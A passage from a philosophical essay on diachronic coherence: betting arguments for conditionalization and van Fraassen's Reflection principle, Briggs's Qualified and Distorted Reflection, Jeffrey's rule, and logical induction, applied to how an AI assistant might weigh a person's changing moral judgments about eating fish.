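Suppose that Ana does have a plan and knows it. If she looks ahead, she can see that if she takes today's bets and learns E, she will go on to make the purchase, so today's bets will cost her 10 cents whatever happens. If refusing costs nothing, she should refuse the sale. Isaac Levi raised this objection in 1987, and Maher worked it out with a decision tree in *Diachronic Rationality* (1992). Maher was attacking the parallel argument for Reflection, but the objection applies to Lewis's argument too.

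Maher compares the later bet to a tax. A person who thinks rain is as likely as not would ordinarily accept an even bet on it. She would turn down the same bet if she had to pay tax on her winnings and couldn't deduct her losses. Her credence in rain hasn't changed, but the bet is no longer even.

Skyrms replied that refusing has a cost too, because the bookie can still offer Ana a bet later. If the study finds E, he will offer her the ticket for 80 cents, and she will buy it because she will then think the price fair. Today she thinks the ticket would be worth only 60 cents if the study found E. She therefore sees a 0.5 probability of overpaying by 20 cents, which is an expected loss of 10 cents. She loses exactly that amount for certain by accepting all the bets. If the bookie adds a tiny bonus to each bet, she does better to accept them all, because she collects more bonuses.

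The bookie's threat to come back is credible. Suppose he starts with the same credences as Ana but conditionalizes. After the study finds E, he thinks the ticket is worth 60 cents and knows that she will pay him 80, so he has good reason to come back and sell it to her.

Rescorla (2022), in *An Improved Dutch Book Theorem for Conditionalization*, finds this reply convincing. The reply seems to work when the plan is up to Ana. She could perhaps avoid the loss by arranging today to be out of the bookie's reach tomorrow. But if she would do that to avoid acting on her future credence, she already thinks that credence is too high, and dropping the plan would be easier.

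But if she can't drop it, for example because she knows that someone is going to drug her, she may be open to a loss through no fault of her own. Maher remarks in a related context that a neighbour could shoot him as he walks past the house, but that going for a walk is not irrational. Skyrms agrees that rationality doesn't require a person to avoid Dutch books in every case. If avoiding them has drawbacks, she has to weigh those against the benefits.

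### Disagreeing with oneself

David Christensen made a more basic objection in 1991. Suppose that Ana's credence in A is 0.6 and her neighbour Ben's is 0.8. A bookie can buy a ticket from Ana for 60 cents and sell it to Ben for 80. Together, Ana and Ben lose 20 cents whether or not A is true, yet neither is irrational; they just disagree. Christensen saw no reason why a disagreement between Ana today and Ana next week should be any worse.

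Briggs answers that inference and planning require a person's opinions to cohere over time. Someone's earlier and later opinions should therefore fit together better than two strangers' opinions would. People can still change their minds, but they shouldn't adopt a policy for doing so that makes no sense given their current opinions.

Skyrms has a shorter and probably better answer. The bets test Ana's current credences together with her current rule for changing them, rather than credences she holds on two different days. She thinks the finding would support a credence of 0.6, but she now plans to respond to it with a credence of 0.8. That conflict is within one person at one time, so the comparison with Ana and Ben doesn't apply.

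Accepting this answer means granting much of Christensen's point, though. If Ana planned nothing and finds herself at 0.8 next week, she and her earlier self are like Ana and Ben, and the bets don't show that either self made a mistake.

Anyone who accepts Lewis's argument must also explain why a nearly identical betting argument doesn't establish Reflection, which most philosophers reject. Briggs proposes a test to separate the two arguments, but Mahtani argues in *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* that the test requires too much of a coherent agent.

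### When the evidence is false

People are sometimes wrong about their evidence. Suppose a newspaper misreports the study, and both Ana and the bookie become certain that it found E when it didn't. The sale is void, and Ana owes 10 cents on the side bet, but she has also bought a ticket for 80 cents. If fish do suffer, the ticket pays $1 and she ends up 10 cents ahead. So the original bets don't guarantee a loss once false evidence is possible.

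Rescorla proved that a different set of bets guarantees Ana a loss, whatever she comes to believe. The bookie makes her purchase conditional as well, refunding her 80 cents if the study didn't really find E. He offers her this bet no matter what either of them believes by then. If Ana is certain of E, she thinks the price is fair. If she is certain that the study didn't find E, she expects a refund and doesn't object to the bet. When the study did find E, she loses 20 cents between the sale and the purchase and wins 10 on the side bet, for a net loss of 10 cents. When it didn't, the sale and the purchase are both void, and she loses 10 cents on the side bet.

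Rescorla also shows that conditionalizers remain safe in this wider setting, but leaves open whether the betting argument for conditionalization succeeds. In later work, Rescorla proves similar results for evidence with an initial probability of 0, where the ordinary formula would require dividing by zero.

Pettigrew (2020), in *Bayesian updating when what you learn might be false*, derives conditionalization from the more general principle that a person's present credences should be a weighted average of the credences she might have later, with the same weights for every claim. Ana's credences violate this principle. Her present credence that the study finds E *and* fish suffer is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Under her plan, it will become 0.80 if she becomes certain of E and 0 if she becomes certain of not-E. Each outcome must have a weight of 0.5, because her credence in E is 0.5 now and will then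 be either 1 or 0. The weighted average is therefore 0.40, which is higher than her present credence of 0.30.

Pettigrew shows that whenever someone's credences fail to average out in this way, a bookie can find a package of payments that she values differently today from how she will value it later, with the difference going in the same direction whatever she learns. For Ana, it could be a ticket that pays

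- $1 if the study finds E and fish suffer,
- nothing if the study finds E and fish don't suffer,
- 80 cents if the study doesn't find E.

Today she values this ticket at 0.30 × $1 + 0.50 × $0.80 = $0.70. Tomorrow she will value it at 80 cents whatever she has learned, because she will either be certain of E and think she has an 80 percent chance of $1, or be certain of not-E and expect the 80 cents. So she sells the ticket for 70 cents today and buys it back for 80 tomorrow. Buying it back cancels her bet, so she loses 10 cents whether or not her evidence was accurate and whether or not fish suffer.

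Pettigrew also gives a version of the argument without money. If a person's present credences are not an average of her possible later ones, some other set of present and later credences would together be more accurate, however the world turns out. This version should reassure readers who doubt that gambling losses have much to do with good reasoning.

Pettigrew's one remaining doubt concerns cases in which the same evidence permits more than one reasonable opinion. At the end of a stressful day, someone leans towards the more extreme of two such opinions. She knows from experience that she will favour the milder one after a night's sleep, although she will have learned nothing new. This violates the averaging principle, because her evening credences differ from the only credences she could have in the morning. Both opinions are reasonable, so any fault must lie in the move from one to the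 other, and Pettigrew can't say whether that move is a fault. Moral judgments may well shift with mood in the same way. If Ana is reliably stricter about fish in the evening than at breakfast, the principle implies that something is wrong, but it doesn't determine which judgment her assistant should follow.

### What the fixed-rule view can borrow

Suppose the assistant knows Ana's credence in A given E, and she says she stands by it. The assistant can then work out today what she should think if the study finds E. If her credence in A after that finding is 0.8 instead, the assistant has reason to ask whether she overreacted. In this case, her earlier opinions already implied what she should think later, so she can be wrong by her own standards. The fixed-rule view says people can make this kind of mistake about their values.

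But Ana may answer that she has reconsidered what such findings show. If so, she has changed her conditional credence, and as long as she hadn't planned to, the bets don't count against her. Lewis's argument requires her plan to match her conditional credences at any one time. It doesn't require her to keep either, whereas the fixed-rule view needs a rule that stays the same while her judgments change.

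The argument also doesn't distinguish the study from the drug. Skyrms discusses Ulysses, who expects the Sirens' song to affect his beliefs about whether it is safe to sail on. Ulysses could make this change of mind agree with conditionalization by deciding beforehand that hearing the song would be conclusive evidence of safety. Skyrms says the proof doesn't imply that he should, and that the decision would itself be a change of credence that needs justification. But no bookie could exploit someone who had believed this about the song all along. The same would be true of Ana if she had always thought that coming to approve of eating fish under the influence of a drug was excellent evidence that eating them is fine, and of Ben if he thought the study had no bearing on whether fish suffer. An AI that learned only that these people conditionalize would not know how any of them responds to evidence.

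Ana's year among vegetarians is further from the cases Lewis's proof covers. She could hardly have listed in advance everything the year might teach her. Rescorla notes that the theorem does not apply when someone acquires new concepts and so begins to consider claims she couldn't have considered before. If Ana comes home with a new way of thinking about animals, she had no earlier credences involving it for a plan to match.

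## When a person should not trust her future judgments

Ana can't plan her response to ideas she hasn't met yet, but before her year among vegetarians she could at least decide to trust whatever she thinks at the end of it. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that a rational person always trusts her future opinions in this way. He called the principle *Reflection*. Let Cr₀ stand for a person's credences now and Cr₁ for her credences at some later time. For any claim A and any number r, Reflection requires that

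Cr₀(A given Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Supposing that a person's later credence in A will be r, her credence in A should now be r. If Ana learned that she will be 70 percent confident next week that fish suffer, she should be 70 percent confident today, without waiting to find out what convinces her. Briggs compares this to treating one's future self as an expert.

Usually Ana won't know what she is going to think. By the laws of probability, though, her present credence in A is a sum with one term for each value r that her later credence might take. Each term multiplies her credence that she will end up at r by her credence in A supposing that she does. Reflection says that the second of these numbers is r itself, so

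Cr₀(A) = the sum, over all r, of Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r) × r

A person's credence has the *martingale property* when it equals the average of the credences she might have in the future, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This property is closely related to Pettigrew's averaging principle. Ana's credence that eating fish is wrong had it before she read the conclusive study, which would either raise that credence to 0.7 or lower it to 0.1. Weighted by how likely she thought each result was, these average to her starting credence of 0.34. She could therefore expect her credence to change, but not to rise or fall on average.

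If Reflection always held, value learning would be much simpler, at least for judgments that behave like credences. The assistant could forecast what Ana will think about fish and act on the forecast without asking how she will come to think it. But it would then have to act on the forecast even if she will think it because somebody has drugged her. So any account of when Reflection fails is also a partial account of which later judgments an AI should discount.

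Van Fraassen defended Reflection with a betting argument like Lewis's, except that the bookie bets on what a person will come to think rather than what evidence she will get. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, gives the example of Delia, who is 70 percent confident that kebabs are healthy. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that by ten o'clock she will be drunk and 90 percent confident of this. Since being drunk would teach her nothing about kebabs, her confidence on the supposition that this happens is still 70 percent, but Reflection requires it to be 90 percent.

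Early in the evening, Delia buys a ticket from the bookie for 4 pence. It pays 20 pence if her credence that kebabs are healthy rises to 0.9, as it will if she gets drunk. She also sells him, for 70 pence, a ticket that pays £1 if kebabs are healthy, and they agree to cancel this sale if her credence doesn't rise. If it does rise, she will buy the same kind of ticket from him for 90 pence. So if she gets drunk, she gains 16 pence on the first ticket and loses 20 pence on the other two. If she stays sober, she loses the 4 pence she paid for the first ticket. Either way she loses 4 pence, although each bet was fair by her credences when she made it.

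Yet Delia seems quite right not to trust her drunken opinions.

### Six reasons for distrust

Briggs sorts the counterexamples to Reflection into six kinds, with a case of each.

- *Future irrationality.* A drug called LSQ makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take it would have to be 99 percent confident of this already.
- *Memory loss.* A woman is eating spaghetti. She knows that she will later forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten, so her credence that she had it tonight will be 0.1. That is no reason to doubt the spaghetti on her plate.
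- *Apparent memory loss.* Monks toss a fair coin to decide how to take a traveller to Shangri-La. If it lands heads, they go through the mountains. If it lands tails, they go by sea, and at the end they replace her memories of the sea with false memories of the mountains. A traveller who is now in the mountains can see where she is, but she knows that after she arrives she will think it no more likely than not that she came this way.
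- *Future misleading evidence.* Persi is a magician, and his friend is 90 percent sure that he knows how a fair coin has landed. He is so persuasive that once he has named a side, she will be certain he is right.
- *Current misleading evidence.* A scientist at a small-town university thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their discoveries after three months, and with good reason, so she suspects that she will too. It seems wrong to abandon the hypothesis before the contrary evidence arrives.
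- *Changes in epistemic standards.* At William James University, all the professors hold that people may to some extent choose what to believe. An agnostic applicant is 90 percent confident that studying there would make her a theist. It would be strange to treat her own enrolment as evidence that God exists.

In the spaghetti case, once the woman has forgotten what she ate for dinner, she would do well to trust what she believed while eating it. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn 2023) therefore keeps van Fraassen's principle for learning and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other changes for the worse. Van Fraassen (1995) noted that most of his critics relied on examples of people who, like Ulysses, foresee a period in which their minds won't work properly. He continued to defend Reflection, but no longer used the argument about bets.

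### What Shangri-La does to conditionalization

The traveller to Shangri-La is also a problem for conditionalization. A person who conditionalizes can never become less sure of something she was certain of, because if her credence in a claim is 1, her credence in it given any evidence she might get is also 1. In the mountains, the traveller is certain that she is there. When she arrives in Shangri-La, her memories of the journey are genuine, but she knows that she would have the same memories if she had come by sea. She therefore lowers her credence that she came through the mountains to 0.5, which seems reasonable but violates conditionalization.

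The woman with the spaghetti is easier to excuse. Mahtani considers an amended version of conditionalization that applies only as long as a person keeps all her old evidence, so forgetting a dinner doesn't violate it. Whether this helps the traveller depends on how one describes her evidence. If one says that she had the mountains in front of her on the road and has only an apparent memory of them on arrival, then she has lost evidence and doesn't violate the amended rule. But the rule then doesn't settle what she should believe about her journey either. *Person moments make sense of anthropics*, an online essay, denies that this case or any of the others Frank Arntzenius presented with it requires anyone to give up conditionalization. Briggs describes the traveller as someone who expects not to conditionalize once the monks have her, and sees nothing wrong with that expectation.

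An assistant that treated every departure from conditionalization as a mistake would try to talk the traveller out of doubts she has good reason to hold.

### How far to trust a later opinion

Briggs keeps Reflection for people who meet two conditions, and calls the result *Qualified Reflection*. It requires that Cr₀(A given Cr₁(A) = r) = r, provided that for every body of evidence B that the person might acquire:

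- She is certain that she will conditionalize. Her later credence in A given B will be the one she has now.
- She is certain that her evidence will be true. Supposing that she becomes certain of B, her credence in B is now 1.

Briggs also assumes that the person knows her own credences, that she will get exactly one of the possible bodies of evidence, and that she can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update.

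Given all this, the principle follows from the laws of probability. Suppose three findings would each bring Ana's credence that fish suffer to 0.7. If she will conditionalize, her present credence that they suffer is 0.7 given any one of the three. If her evidence is sure to be true, she will end up at 0.7 only if one of the three findings holds. Her present credence that fish suffer, supposing that she ends up at 0.7, is therefore an average of three numbers that are all 0.7, which is 0.7.

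*Superconditioning* (2024) proves that a move from a person's present credences to a set of possible later ones can count as conditionalization exactly when it satisfies a generalized form of Reflection. Very roughly, then, some bigger table could account for Ana's year among vegetarians if her credences before she left fitted together with the ones she might return with in the way Reflection requires.

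Most of the counterexamples fail one of the conditions. Someone who expects to take LSQ expects either not to conditionalize or, if the drug makes her believe in evidence that doesn't exist, to have false evidence. The spaghetti eater, the traveller and Persi's friend all expect not to conditionalize. The small-town scientist meets both conditions, and Briggs accepts that she should lower her confidence now. This is easier to accept than it first appears, because if she thinks that true and representative evidence is about to count against her hypothesis, she already has a reason to doubt it. If she thinks the coming evidence will mislead her, she is in the same position as Persi's friend and need not lower her confidence because of it.

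The conditions also fit two of the four ways Ana might have changed her mind about fish. She can trust the opinion she will form by conditionalizing on a sound study, and she needn't trust the one she will have after the drug. The conditions fit less well with her comparison between the dog and the cod. The comparison brings her no new evidence to conditionalize on, so Qualified Reflection gives her no reason to trust the result in advance, yet most people would trust careful thought more than almost anything else that might change their minds. It is therefore better to treat the conditions as sufficient for trusting a change than as necessary.

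They are also very strict. Someone with even a slight suspicion that she will fail to conditionalize gets no guidance from Qualified Reflection, and that includes nearly everyone. Briggs therefore offers a second principle, *Distorted Reflection*, which applies a discount:

Cr₀(A given Cr₁(A) = r) = r − Dᵣ

Dᵣ is the amount by which the person expects r to exceed the credence that her evidence will support, judged by her present standards. It is negative if she expects r to be too low.

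Take Persi, and suppose he says that the coin landed heads. His friend thinks there is a 90 percent chance that he knows, in which case he is right, and a 10 percent chance that he is guessing, in which case he is right half the time. His report should therefore bring her to 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. It will in fact make her certain, so the discount is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and

Cr₀(heads given Cr₁(heads) = 1) = 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

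Suppose instead that Persi talks faster when he is guessing. If he says "heads" slowly, his friend will be right to be certain. If he says it quickly, she should stay at 0.5 but will become certain anyway. She thinks there is a 0.45 chance that he will say it slowly and convince her, and a 0.05 chance that he will say it quickly and convince her. The discount is (0.45 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.5) / 0.5, which is again 0.05. She should discount her later certainty by the same amount whether she expects to be slightly too confident every time or much too confident one time in ten.

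Persi's friend also satisfies the martingale property, even though she violates Reflection. She expects to become overconfident, with a 0.5 probability of becoming certain of heads and a 0.5 probability of becoming certain of tails, so her expected future probability of heads equals her current 0.5. An assistant that only checked whether Ana's judgments were drifting in a predictable direction would not notice that someone had manipulated them in this way.

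An assistant could apply the discount to Ana. Suppose it forecasts that next year she will be 90 percent confident that fish suffer. Ana thinks that if this happens, there is a three-in-four chance that she will have read research that supports a credence of 0.9, and a one-in-four chance that she will have fallen for a slick campaign whose evidence supports only 0.5. The discount is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.1, so on hearing the forecast she should move to 0.8. If she thought that only something like LSQ could bring her to 0.9, the discount would remove the forecast's entire effect, and she should keep her current credence.

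But to calculate this, the assistant needs to know how much the research and the campaign ought to persuade Ana, and it takes those figures from her present credences. Distorted Reflection follows from the laws of probability. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which is useful because it breaks a hard calculation into easier ones. Ana can't use Distorted Reflection to check whether her present way of weighing evidence is any good. Rescorla gives an example of a person who has reason to doubt even her present credences. A witness to a crime is 95 percent confident that John did it, but she also has strong evidence that very confident witnesses tend to be overconfident. On the supposition that her credence is now 0.95, she may reasonably think the probability that John did it is lower than that.

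### Incoherence and self-doubt

Delia still loses 4 pence. If she has done nothing wrong, Briggs needs to explain why nearly the same bets show a fault in someone who plans not to conditionalize.

The explanation relies on a distinction between *incoherence* and *self-doubt*. A man who believes that it is raining and also that it isn't is incoherent, because the two beliefs can't both be true. A man who believes that he has contradictory beliefs about the rain is only doubting himself, and what he believes could be true. Similarly, someone who plans not to conditionalize is incoherent, but Delia only suspects that she will fail to do so.

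To distinguish incoherence from self-doubt, Briggs proposes a *suppositional test*, which evaluates the bets a person actually makes in other possible worlds, including worlds where she has different credences and would have bet differently. The bets reveal incoherence only if they lose money in all of these worlds. If Delia stays sober, she makes only the two early bets and loses 4 pence. But in a world where she gets drunk, her credence rises and kebabs are unhealthy, those two bets would win her 16 + 70 = 86 pence, so they reveal only self-doubt.

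Briggs follows Lewis in assuming that the person who fails to conditionalize can't be wrong about her evidence. The test then leaves out every world in which that evidence is false, and her bets lose money in all the others.

Mahtani's *Diachronic Dutch Books* objects that a person's own credences can be part of her evidence. Suppose that at ten o'clock someone offers Delia another bet on kebabs, and she learns from her own response exactly how confident she is. The test now excludes worlds in which her credence is different, just as it excluded worlds with different evidence for the person who fails to conditionalize. Delia's bets lose money in all the remaining worlds, so the test classifies her as incoherent. But all that has changed is that she knows her own mind better, and it's hard to see how that could make her incoherent.

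Briggs accepted this result in correspondence with Mahtani. On this stricter view, a coherent person must be certain that she will conditionalize, and doing so by luck isn't enough. Mahtani replies with the example of a spectator at a chess match. A master has told the spectator that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves, and she knows the rules well enough to work out which. She runs through the moves quickly and gets the right answer, but she isn't quite sure that she made no mistake. She could have been more careful, but calling her "incoherent" is far too strong. Mahtani concludes that the test fails, and that the betting arguments for conditionalization and Reflection either both succeed or both fail.

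The objection seems right about the test, but there may be other ways to separate the two arguments. Mahtani later proposed that bets reveal incoherence only if they would lose money whatever their non-logical words meant. Delia's bets don't reveal incoherence by this test, because their loss depends on what "credence" means. Rescorla objects that people bet on claims, not uninterpreted sentences, and instead questions whether the bookie can carry out his plan. The bookie has to know at ten o'clock whether Delia's credence has really risen to 0.9, and people can be wrong about even their own credences. A defence lawyer, for example, may talk himself into thinking that he doubts his client's guilt when he is sure of it. If such mistakes are possible, no set of bets can guarantee a loss to a person who conditionalizes, even if she violates Reflection.

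How much this settles is still disputed. Zollman and Dorst (2024) point out in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* that someone who knows she acts reliably on her credences can discover them by watching which bets she accepts. If she violated Reflection only because she didn't know her credences, the violation would tend to disappear as soon as she acted.

Zollman and Dorst also describe a case that can be adapted to Ana. Her credence that fish suffer is 0.5. If they do suffer, she will find out, and her credence will rise to 1. If they don't, it will stay at 0.5, and because she isn't aware of her own credence, she won't realise that the lack of change shows that fish don't suffer. Her expected later credence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, but it would be absurd for her to raise her credence to 0.75 today for that reason. She still has every reason to leave a decision about fish to her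 later self, who will either know the truth or be no worse informed than she is now. An assistant could therefore be right to wait for Ana's later judgment even when it would be wrong to act now on the average of its forecasts of that judgment.

### William James University

Of the six cases, William James University is the closest to a change of values, since it is the applicant's standards that change there. Briggs offers three readings of it:

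- She may think that the university would ruin her judgment. Then it is like LSQ, and she needn't trust the theist she would become.
- She may think of it as purely educational. Perhaps she is bad at gathering evidence about God, and the professors would make her sensitive to evidence of a more sentimental kind. Then she meets both conditions of Qualified Reflection, and supposing that she will come out with a credence of 0.9 that God exists, her credence should be 0.9 now.
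- She may expect some of each. The university might provide her with real evidence and also teach her to overvalue it slightly, or she may be unsure whether it would do her good or harm. Then she should apply a discount, as Persi's friend does.

Ana's year among vegetarians can be interpreted in the same ways. If an assistant could estimate how much the year had taught her and how much it had only worn her down, it could determine how far to follow her judgment afterward.

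On the purely educational reading, an applicant who plans to enrol should already have a credence in God equal to the average of her possible later credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Suppose her credence is now 0.5, and she is 90 percent confident of coming out with a credence of 0.9. Even if she became a convinced atheist with a credence of 0 in the remaining 10 percent of cases, the average would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. So either she should be close to theism before her first lecture, or she expects the university to do something to her besides supplying evidence. Likewise, if Ana were confident that a year with vegetarians would turn her against eating fish, and would do so only by teaching her things, she would have little reason to wait a year before changing her mind. Many people in her position would still want to see for themselves, which suggests that they expect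 more from such a year than evidence.

The three readings largely leave out what made the case distinctive. The new standards either damage the applicant's judgment or give her access to evidence that she then assesses by her old standards. Suppose she now thinks a feeling of awe in a cathedral would support a credence of 0.55 in God, but after her degree the same feeling would bring her to 0.9. By her current standards, the new figure is too high by 0.35. The professors may understand better than she does how much such feelings are worth as evidence, but the discount treats what they taught her about awe the same way it treats the effect of a drug.

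She can avoid this if she already trusts the professors somewhat. Just as a patient may believe a doctor whose reasoning she can't follow, the applicant may think that if people with this training end up with a credence of 0.9, that opinion probably has some merit. Distorted Reflection allows for this, because the discount depends on her present credence in God given both her later evidence and her later opinion. The more she trusts the training, the smaller the discount. But the formula takes her trust as given, so an applicant who trusts the professors completely and one who doesn't trust them at all can both be coherent.

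Briggs admits that the account can't accommodate a university that gives its students good reason to question conditionalization itself. Qualified Reflection assumes that a person can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update, and the discount measures how far she will depart from it. A student who learned to doubt the rule and updated in some other way would therefore count as having gone wrong, however good her reasons were.

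For beliefs, this may be a small drawback, because the case for conditionalization is strong and education rarely affects it. Applying the same method to values would have a larger drawback. Friends, children and illness all change how much weight people give to things they already knew about, and nobody has a betting argument to show that the earlier weights were correct. An assistant that discounted Ana's later judgments in this way would measure them against the weights it first recorded. If her year among vegetarians taught her to weigh animal suffering better, the assistant would count the improvement as an error unless she had trusted the vegetarians beforehand.

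## The view that the rule itself is open to revision

On Richard Jeffrey's view, a student who comes to doubt conditionalization hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Jeffrey devised the rule Ana used to reach 0.58 after the suggestive study, and he didn't consider even that rule compulsory. According to his *radical probabilism*, a rational person need not be certain of anything she observes, and she may revise her credences in ways she could never have described beforehand. Her credences must still be coherent, but that requirement doesn't give her a formula for revising them. Jeffrey developed this position for beliefs, and it makes the strongest case for the open-rule view.

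Jeffrey was arguing against an older philosopher, C. I. Lewis (not the David Lewis of the betting argument), whose dictum was "No probability without certainty". Skyrms (2006), in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, traces the dictum to the idea that people must get their probabilities by conditionalizing on evidence. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, retells Jeffrey's counterexample. Someone inspects a cloth by candlelight and becomes 70 percent confident that it is green, 25 percent that it is blue and 5 percent that it is violet. If she conditionalized, she must have become certain of something that supports exactly those figures. Jeffrey thought that nobody could say what it was. The most anyone can do is report how the look of the cloth affected her credences.

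In 2020 Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, restated Jeffrey's position for people who design reasoning machines. In Demski's version, how a person may revise her credences depends on whether she becomes certain of what she learns and whether she knows beforehand how she will respond to it. If both are true, David Lewis's argument applies and she must conditionalize. If she knows how she will respond but the evidence leaves her uncertain, she must use Jeffrey's rule. If she doesn't know how she will respond, coherence permits almost any single change, except that a credence of 0 can never rise.

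### Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence

Suppose an experience changes a person's credence in A to c. Jeffrey's rule then sets her credence in any other claim B:

new P(B) = c × P(B given A) + (1 − c) × P(B given not-A)

If c is 1, the second term disappears and the rule is ordinary conditionalization. The rule allows A to be uncertain, but it still assumes rigidity, because both conditional credences on the right are the ones she had before. This is reasonable only if the experience bears on B only through A. Without an assumption like this, as Skyrms points out, there is no coherence argument for Jeffrey's rule. There is also none for conditionalizing on A, even if she has become certain of A.

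The rule's results can also depend on the order of events. Suppose Ana has a credence of 0.5 that cod suffer and 0.5 that salmon do, and thinks it 80 percent likely that either both suffer or neither does. One experience raises her credence about salmon to 0.6, and a later one raises her credence about cod to 0.6. She ends up at 0.60 for cod and about 0.62 for salmon. If the experiences come in the opposite order, she ends up at about 0.62 for cod and 0.60 for salmon.

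The computer scientist Judea Pearl preferred a method called *virtual evidence*, which avoids this. It multiplies the odds on A by how many times likelier the experience would be if A were true than if A were false. If Ana's credence that fish suffer is 0.4, her odds are 2 to 3. A study whose results are six times likelier if fish suffer changes them to 12 to 3, a credence of 0.8. A second, independent study of the same strength changes them to 72 to 3, or 0.96, and the order of the studies makes no difference. Jeffrey's rule takes a final credence as its input, so a second experience that "puts her at 0.8" would leave her credence unchanged. *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind*, by Jacobs, interprets Jeffrey's rule as correction and Pearl's method as improvement.

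### How rigidity fails

Suppose instead that Ana's credence that eating fish is wrong, given that they suffer, is 0.5. Then she learns that they do suffer. Conditionalization and Jeffrey's rule with c equal to 1 would both put her credence that eating them is wrong at 0.5. But she had little reason to consider how much the suffering should count while it was only a supposition. Now she thinks about it for a week and arrives at 0.8. She hadn't planned to revise her credence this way, so David Lewis's argument doesn't apply to her.

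A defender of fixed rules will suspect that she learned something else during the week. This does explain some failures of rigidity, and Pearl found one by asking about the candle in Jeffrey's example instead of the cloth. Suppose the cloth is either green or violet, the candle gives either white or greenish light, and all four combinations are equally likely. Green cloth always looks green. Violet cloth looks green one time in ten in white light and nine times in ten in greenish light.

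Someone now sees cloth that looks green, and her credence that it is green rises from 1/2 to 2/3. She used to think the cloth's colour had nothing to do with the candle, so Jeffrey's rule leaves her credence in greenish light at 0.5. That credence should be about 0.63, because greenish light would help to explain what she saw. Her old conditional credences no longer hold, since the light is now 90 percent likely to be greenish if the cloth is violet. She can correct this by conditionalizing on how the cloth looked, or by applying virtual evidence to all four combinations of cloth colour and light.

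Yablo doubts that people can always make such repairs. Al and Betty each toss a coin, and a friend learns that at least one of them got heads. If she learns it from a sign that says just that, three equally likely results remain, and her credence that both got heads should be 1/3, as conditionalization requires. Suppose instead that she sees one coin land heads, but not the other, and can't tell whose coin she saw. The other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, so her credence in two heads should be 1/2. Yablo thinks she got a hint about how it came to be true that at least one coin landed heads, and that conditionalizing on that claim alone ignores the hint.

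The usual reply is that she learned more than the bare claim. She learned that the coin on the left landed heads, and conditionalizing on that gives 1/2. This seems plainly right for the single coin. Yablo has a better point about messier cases, such as when she glimpses a heads-up coin twice, a few seconds apart, and it may or may not be the same coin. A full description of what she saw would be bafflingly complex, and she never had any credences conditional on it. Somebody could invent them afterwards so that she seems to have conditionalized, but she can't use them when she has to decide what to think.

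Yablo's alternative is *active conditioning*. The agent estimates how likely it is that her observation showed her each of the facts that might make the claim true. She then averages her old credences given each possibility, weighted by those estimates. This method uses hints, but it is still a rule and still relies on old conditional credences. Yablo's examples therefore count against conditionalizing on a bare claim, but a better rule might stay fixed.

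Ana's week of thought is harder to account for, because it need not involve a hint or an unnoticed observation. One could still describe it as virtual evidence: her odds went from 1:1 to 4:1, as if she had found something four times more likely to turn up if eating animals that suffer is wrong than if it isn't. Skyrms also notes that when there are finitely many possibilities, any change of credence fits Jeffrey's rule if one applies the rule to the most detailed of them. So in a sense Ana never breaks the rule. But the ratio of four comes from her final credence, so an assistant that needs to forecast her views can't calculate it until she has finished thinking.

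### Learning by thinking

Demski gives up rigidity mainly because people can improve their opinions just by thinking for longer. Jeffrey's arguments concerned uncertain perception, and Demski is surprised that Jeffrey got so far without this motive.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, explain why ordinary probability theory can't represent such thinking. Someone may know exactly which program a computer is running and still be unsure of its output, because she hasn't done the calculation herself. Suppose the program checks whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from any truth of arithmetic, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require her to be at least as sure of what follows from a claim as of the claim itself. A perfect reasoner of the standard kind would therefore already know the digit and have nothing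 to gain by thinking about it.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe another kind of reasoner, a *logical inductor*, whose credences in mathematical claims improve with time. Each day it sets a price on every sentence of a formal language, and a price of 30 cents means a credence of 0.3. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another. Imaginary traders buy and sell tickets at these prices, and each ticket pays $1 if its sentence is true. Each trader's strategy must be computable in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

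This condition is weaker than a ban on Dutch books. A trader may make some money from the reasoner, and traders with slower strategies don't count. But it still implies that, if there is no quick way to predict the distant digits of pi, a logical inductor learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 percent. The inductor also learns many patterns among mathematical claims long before anyone could prove the individual cases.

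Ana's comparison of the dog and the cod looks like this kind of learning. She observed nothing new, but she worked out more of what her existing knowledge implied. The parallel is imperfect, because a calculation can determine the digit of pi and nobody has a comparable procedure for ethics. Moral questions may be more like sentences that a set of axioms can neither prove nor refute. A logical inductor's credence in such a sentence converges to a value between 0 and 1, and two logical inductors can converge to different values. If eating fish is a question of this kind, two careful versions of Ana could think about it forever and still disagree, without either making a mistake.

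### What still constrains a person who changes her mind

Coherence permits almost any single change but restricts the pattern of changes. One restriction is the martingale property, which Skyrms derives without assuming any model of how people revise their credences.

The betting argument for this property partly avoids the problem that nobody could settle a bet on ethics. Suppose Ana's credence that eating fish is wrong is 0.34, but she expects it to average 0.60 next year. A bookie pays her 34 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if eating fish is wrong. He also charges her 60 cents for a promise to pay her next year whatever she then thinks the ticket is worth. Next year he sells her the ticket back at that price and uses the money to keep his promise. He is 26 cents ahead, and nobody has had to find out whether eating fish is wrong. The argument still requires Ana to value the ticket, which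 would be odd if she thought it could never pay out. Skyrms assumes here that the truth comes out eventually, perhaps on Judgment Day.

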